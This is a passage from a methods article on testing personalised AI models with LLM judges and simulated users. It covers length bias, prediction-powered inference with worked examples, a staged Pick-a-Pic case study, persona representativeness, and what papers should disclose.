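Here b is the effect of length, and σ(a) is the win rate when both answers are equally long. Suppose the personalised answers win 60% of the time and are always 100 characters longer. A separate experiment that varies only length gives b = 0.45 for a difference of that size, which is about the effect Kirk and colleagues found. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are 0.41, so a = 0.41 − 0.45 = −0.04. The win rate at equal length is then 49%, so the extra length would account for the personalised model's entire advantage.

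This adjustment can also hide a real success. If some users want long answers and others want short ones, a good personalised model should vary the length of its answers, and adjusting for length removes part of what it learned. A study can avoid this by estimating b separately for users with different tastes, or by reporting results with and without the adjustment.

A study can repeat its comparison with an unrelated judge, one that did not write the personas, label the training data or guide the method during training. The judge should not know which method wrote each answer, and it should see every pair in both orders. If the win rate falls from 65% with the first judge to about 50% with the new one, the method has learned the first judge's taste. If the win rate does not fall, the two judges may still share a stereotype, so the study should also test the new judge on some of the same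 users' real choices. If it predicts only 57% of them correctly, its verdicts are weak evidence of whether a new answer suits those users.

### Correcting a large proxy test with a small human one

Researchers who can afford a few hundred human judgements, but not ten thousand, can use the human sample to correct the proxy. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Write f(x) for the judge's verdict on comparison x and y for the real user's verdict, with 1 for the personalised answer and 0 for the ordinary one. The judge alone assesses N comparisons, while both the judge and the users assess another n. Hullman and colleagues give the formula in two equivalent forms, of which the simpler is

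corrected mean = (average of f over the N comparisons) + (average of y − f over the n shared comparisons).

Suppose a judge picks the personalised answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. The shared sample has 400 comparisons, with these results:

| | User picks personalised | User picks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge picks personalised** | 188 | 96 |
| **Judge picks ordinary** | 44 | 72 |

On these 400, the judge picks the personalised answer 284 times (71%) and the users pick it 232 times (58%). The users' rate is 13 percentage points lower, so the corrected win rate is 70 − 13 = 57%.

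The correction removes the judge's bias, but the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human judgements alone. In this example, its margin of error is 5.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the 400 human judgements alone. The judge agrees with users on only 65% of comparisons, so using its verdicts at full weight adds more noise than it removes.

A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the error:

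corrected mean = (average of y) − λ × (average of f on the shared comparisons − average of f on the others).

When λ = 1, this reduces to the first formula. Here the best λ is about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 57.7% with a margin of 4.7 points. Adding the 10,000 extra verdicts makes the estimate from 400 human judgements about as precise as one from 428 human judgements alone. If the judge and users agreed on 90% of comparisons, it would be about as precise as one from 1,000.

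In practice, adding simulated data to human data has brought only small gains in precision. Hullman and colleagues report a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one based on 11,275 human decisions. In two social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. They also ask whether researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias in the simulated data would be just as happy using the human data alone. In many personalisation studies, they probably would be.

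The shared comparisons should be a random sample of the same users and prompts as the rest, and researchers must not use them to tune the judge. A study that compares two methods needs a separate correction for each, because the judge may overrate one method's style. Even a small error rate can bias the results when the errors favour one side. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

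Correcting an average does not improve individual predictions. If a judge swaps the preferences of two users who disagree, its average is still right, so the correction is zero and both predictions remain wrong. Correcting the judge for one person would take many of that person's judgements. With only ten, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points.

A proxy needs no correction if researchers use it only to decide which methods to test on people, though it can still lead them to waste effort testing methods that don't work. In 156 psychology and management experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

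### A staged test on Pick-a-Pic

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a study can move from invented preferences to real ones. It uses Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset with user IDs, in which people typed prompts for an image generator and chose between two results. The same design would work equally well for chatbot answers.

The PAT method gives every image 50 scores that summarise visual attributes such as colour palette and mood. It uses each user's past choices to estimate how much weight they give each score, and the weighted total guides a generator towards images the user should like.

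The first test used five synthetic users with known weights on five simpler scores, such as colourfulness and how well the image matches the prompt. After learning from 100 choices, PAT predicted 89–91% of each user's other choices, compared with 77–82% for the best single score. Its estimates of the weights were less accurate. For one user, it estimated a weight of 0.44 on the fifth score when the true weight was 0.22, and 0 on the second score when the true weight was 0.11. It still predicted 89% of that user's choices, probably because several of the scores overlap. Predicting choices is therefore weaker evidence than recovering preferences, and a paper that tries to explain what a user likes should report both.

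The next stage used the recorded choices of 631 real people. The researchers held out 50 choices per person and trained on the rest. PAT predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for a version with one set of weights for everybody. Personal weights improved accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points at every amount of data.

This is good evidence that fitting weights to each person improves predictions, but the weights may reflect more than personal taste. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts. Someone who mostly asks for portraits may get weights that capture what nearly everyone likes in a portrait, and these would predict their choices better than weights averaged over all subjects. Predicting each person's choices with the weights of someone who asks for similar subjects would help settle this, as would having everyone judge the same images. Bai and colleagues report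 neither test. They also describe holding out pairs of images, not whole prompts, so the same prompt may have appeared in both training and testing.

In the last stage, Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated ten new images per user with and without PAT's guidance. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user's taste from ten recorded choices, then judged which image suited the profile better.

| Method | Win rate against the ordinary generator |
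|---|---|
| PAT | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning the generator on user profiles | 58.5% |
| Adding a written profile to the prompt | 55.7% |

PAT passes the plain-prompt control, which here is the comparison with a written profile. Bai and colleagues also checked whether PAT's images were better in general. The images won only 45–52% of comparisons on four general measures of quality and match to the prompt, so general quality is unlikely to explain the result.

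But PAT could have pushed all users' images towards a style that GPT-5.5 associates with strong personal taste. The same judge could check this with little extra work by comparing each user's images with ones made using population-wide weights or another user's weights. No person judged the new images, and the paper doesn't report how often GPT-5.5's profiles predict the users' recorded choices. The study supports a claim about predicting real people's choices, but its evidence that PAT makes images they prefer depends on GPT-5.5.

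### Whom do the simulated users represent, and in what respect?

Many studies leave the intended population vague. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies published between 2023 and 2025. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43% were aimed at an undefined "general population". In 60%, the interaction with the model was fully constructed and unlikely to resemble real use. For example, researchers might paste someone's survey answers into the prompt as a description, which few users would do.

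Their checklist has six parts:

- **Application:** the task, the ability under test and the intended use.
- **Population:** the people represented, and the attributes that describe them.
- **Data source:** where the personas came from and how the researchers built them.
- **Ecological validity:** whether the personas match the relevant population, rest on evidence about real people and appear in a realistic interaction.
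- **Reproducibility:** whether the code, full dataset and documentation are public.
- **Generalisability:** comparisons with other datasets and between social groups, along with limitations, funding and the researchers' own backgrounds.

The checklist is useful because it treats realistic people and realistic use as separate requirements. Personas drawn from census records can have the right mix of ages and incomes and still ask questions that real people like them would never ask. However, a study could meet most of the checklist's requirements without asking anyone which answer they prefer, so good documentation can't replace the controls.

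*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated answers behave like people's. It compares nine language models with data from twenty human sources, mostly surveys, using eleven tests of three kinds of validity. Internal validity here concerns how answers change when researchers repeat or reword a question. Construct validity concerns whether answers to related questions fit together as people's do. External validity covers the spread of answers in a population, differences between individuals and reactions to experiments. The researchers set no overall pass mark, because the tests that matter depend on the claim being made.

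This benchmark counts too much consistency as an error. When the same personality question appeared twice, people gave the same answer 73% of the time, while Google's Gemma 4 did so 99% of the time. Simulated users this consistent make individual tastes look easier to learn than they are.

Matching a population's answers to each question doesn't guarantee realistic simulated people either. As a control, the researchers built an artificial population by drawing each answer separately from the real distribution for that question. It matched the totals closely, but its correlations between personality traits were off by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.04 for a control that also modelled the links between questions. Simulated chatbot users such as those of Barreto and colleagues have the same weakness, because their likes and dislikes are drawn independently.

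The most relevant test of a claim that one method beats another is whether a change affects models' responses as much as people's. In 24 comparisons that varied who made a policy argument, the average effect on people's ratings was 0.52 points on a 0–10 scale. The models' average errors ranged from 0.23 to 1.10 points, so some were larger than the effect.

Richer profiles made some models better at predicting individuals' answers, but not all. Compared with demographic details alone, adding a person's earlier survey answers and a summary of their self-description reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's error by 0.04–0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. Mistral Small's error rose slightly, although missing answers make that result uncertain. Researchers therefore need to validate the exact combination of model and profile they use. These tests only cover survey answers, so a model that passes them could still wrongly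 predict which chatbot answer a person would like.

### What a paper that uses a proxy should disclose

- **The claim:** which of the four claims the paper makes, and for which people and tasks.
- **The substitutions:** what replaced the user, prompt, responses and judgement, and which parts of the original dataset the researchers discarded.
- **The simulated users:** how many there are, how the researchers chose their tastes, how often they disagree on the same pair and how consistent they are.
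- **The models involved:** which ones wrote the personas and responses, labelled the data, guided training and judged the results, including any that did more than one of these jobs.
- **The controls:** the result of each one, or a statement that the researchers did not run it.
- **The human evidence:** how many people took part, how many judgements each one made, and whether they chose for themselves or on someone else's behalf.
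- **The materials:** the full set of prompts, personas, responses and judging instructions, so that others can repeat the test with real users.
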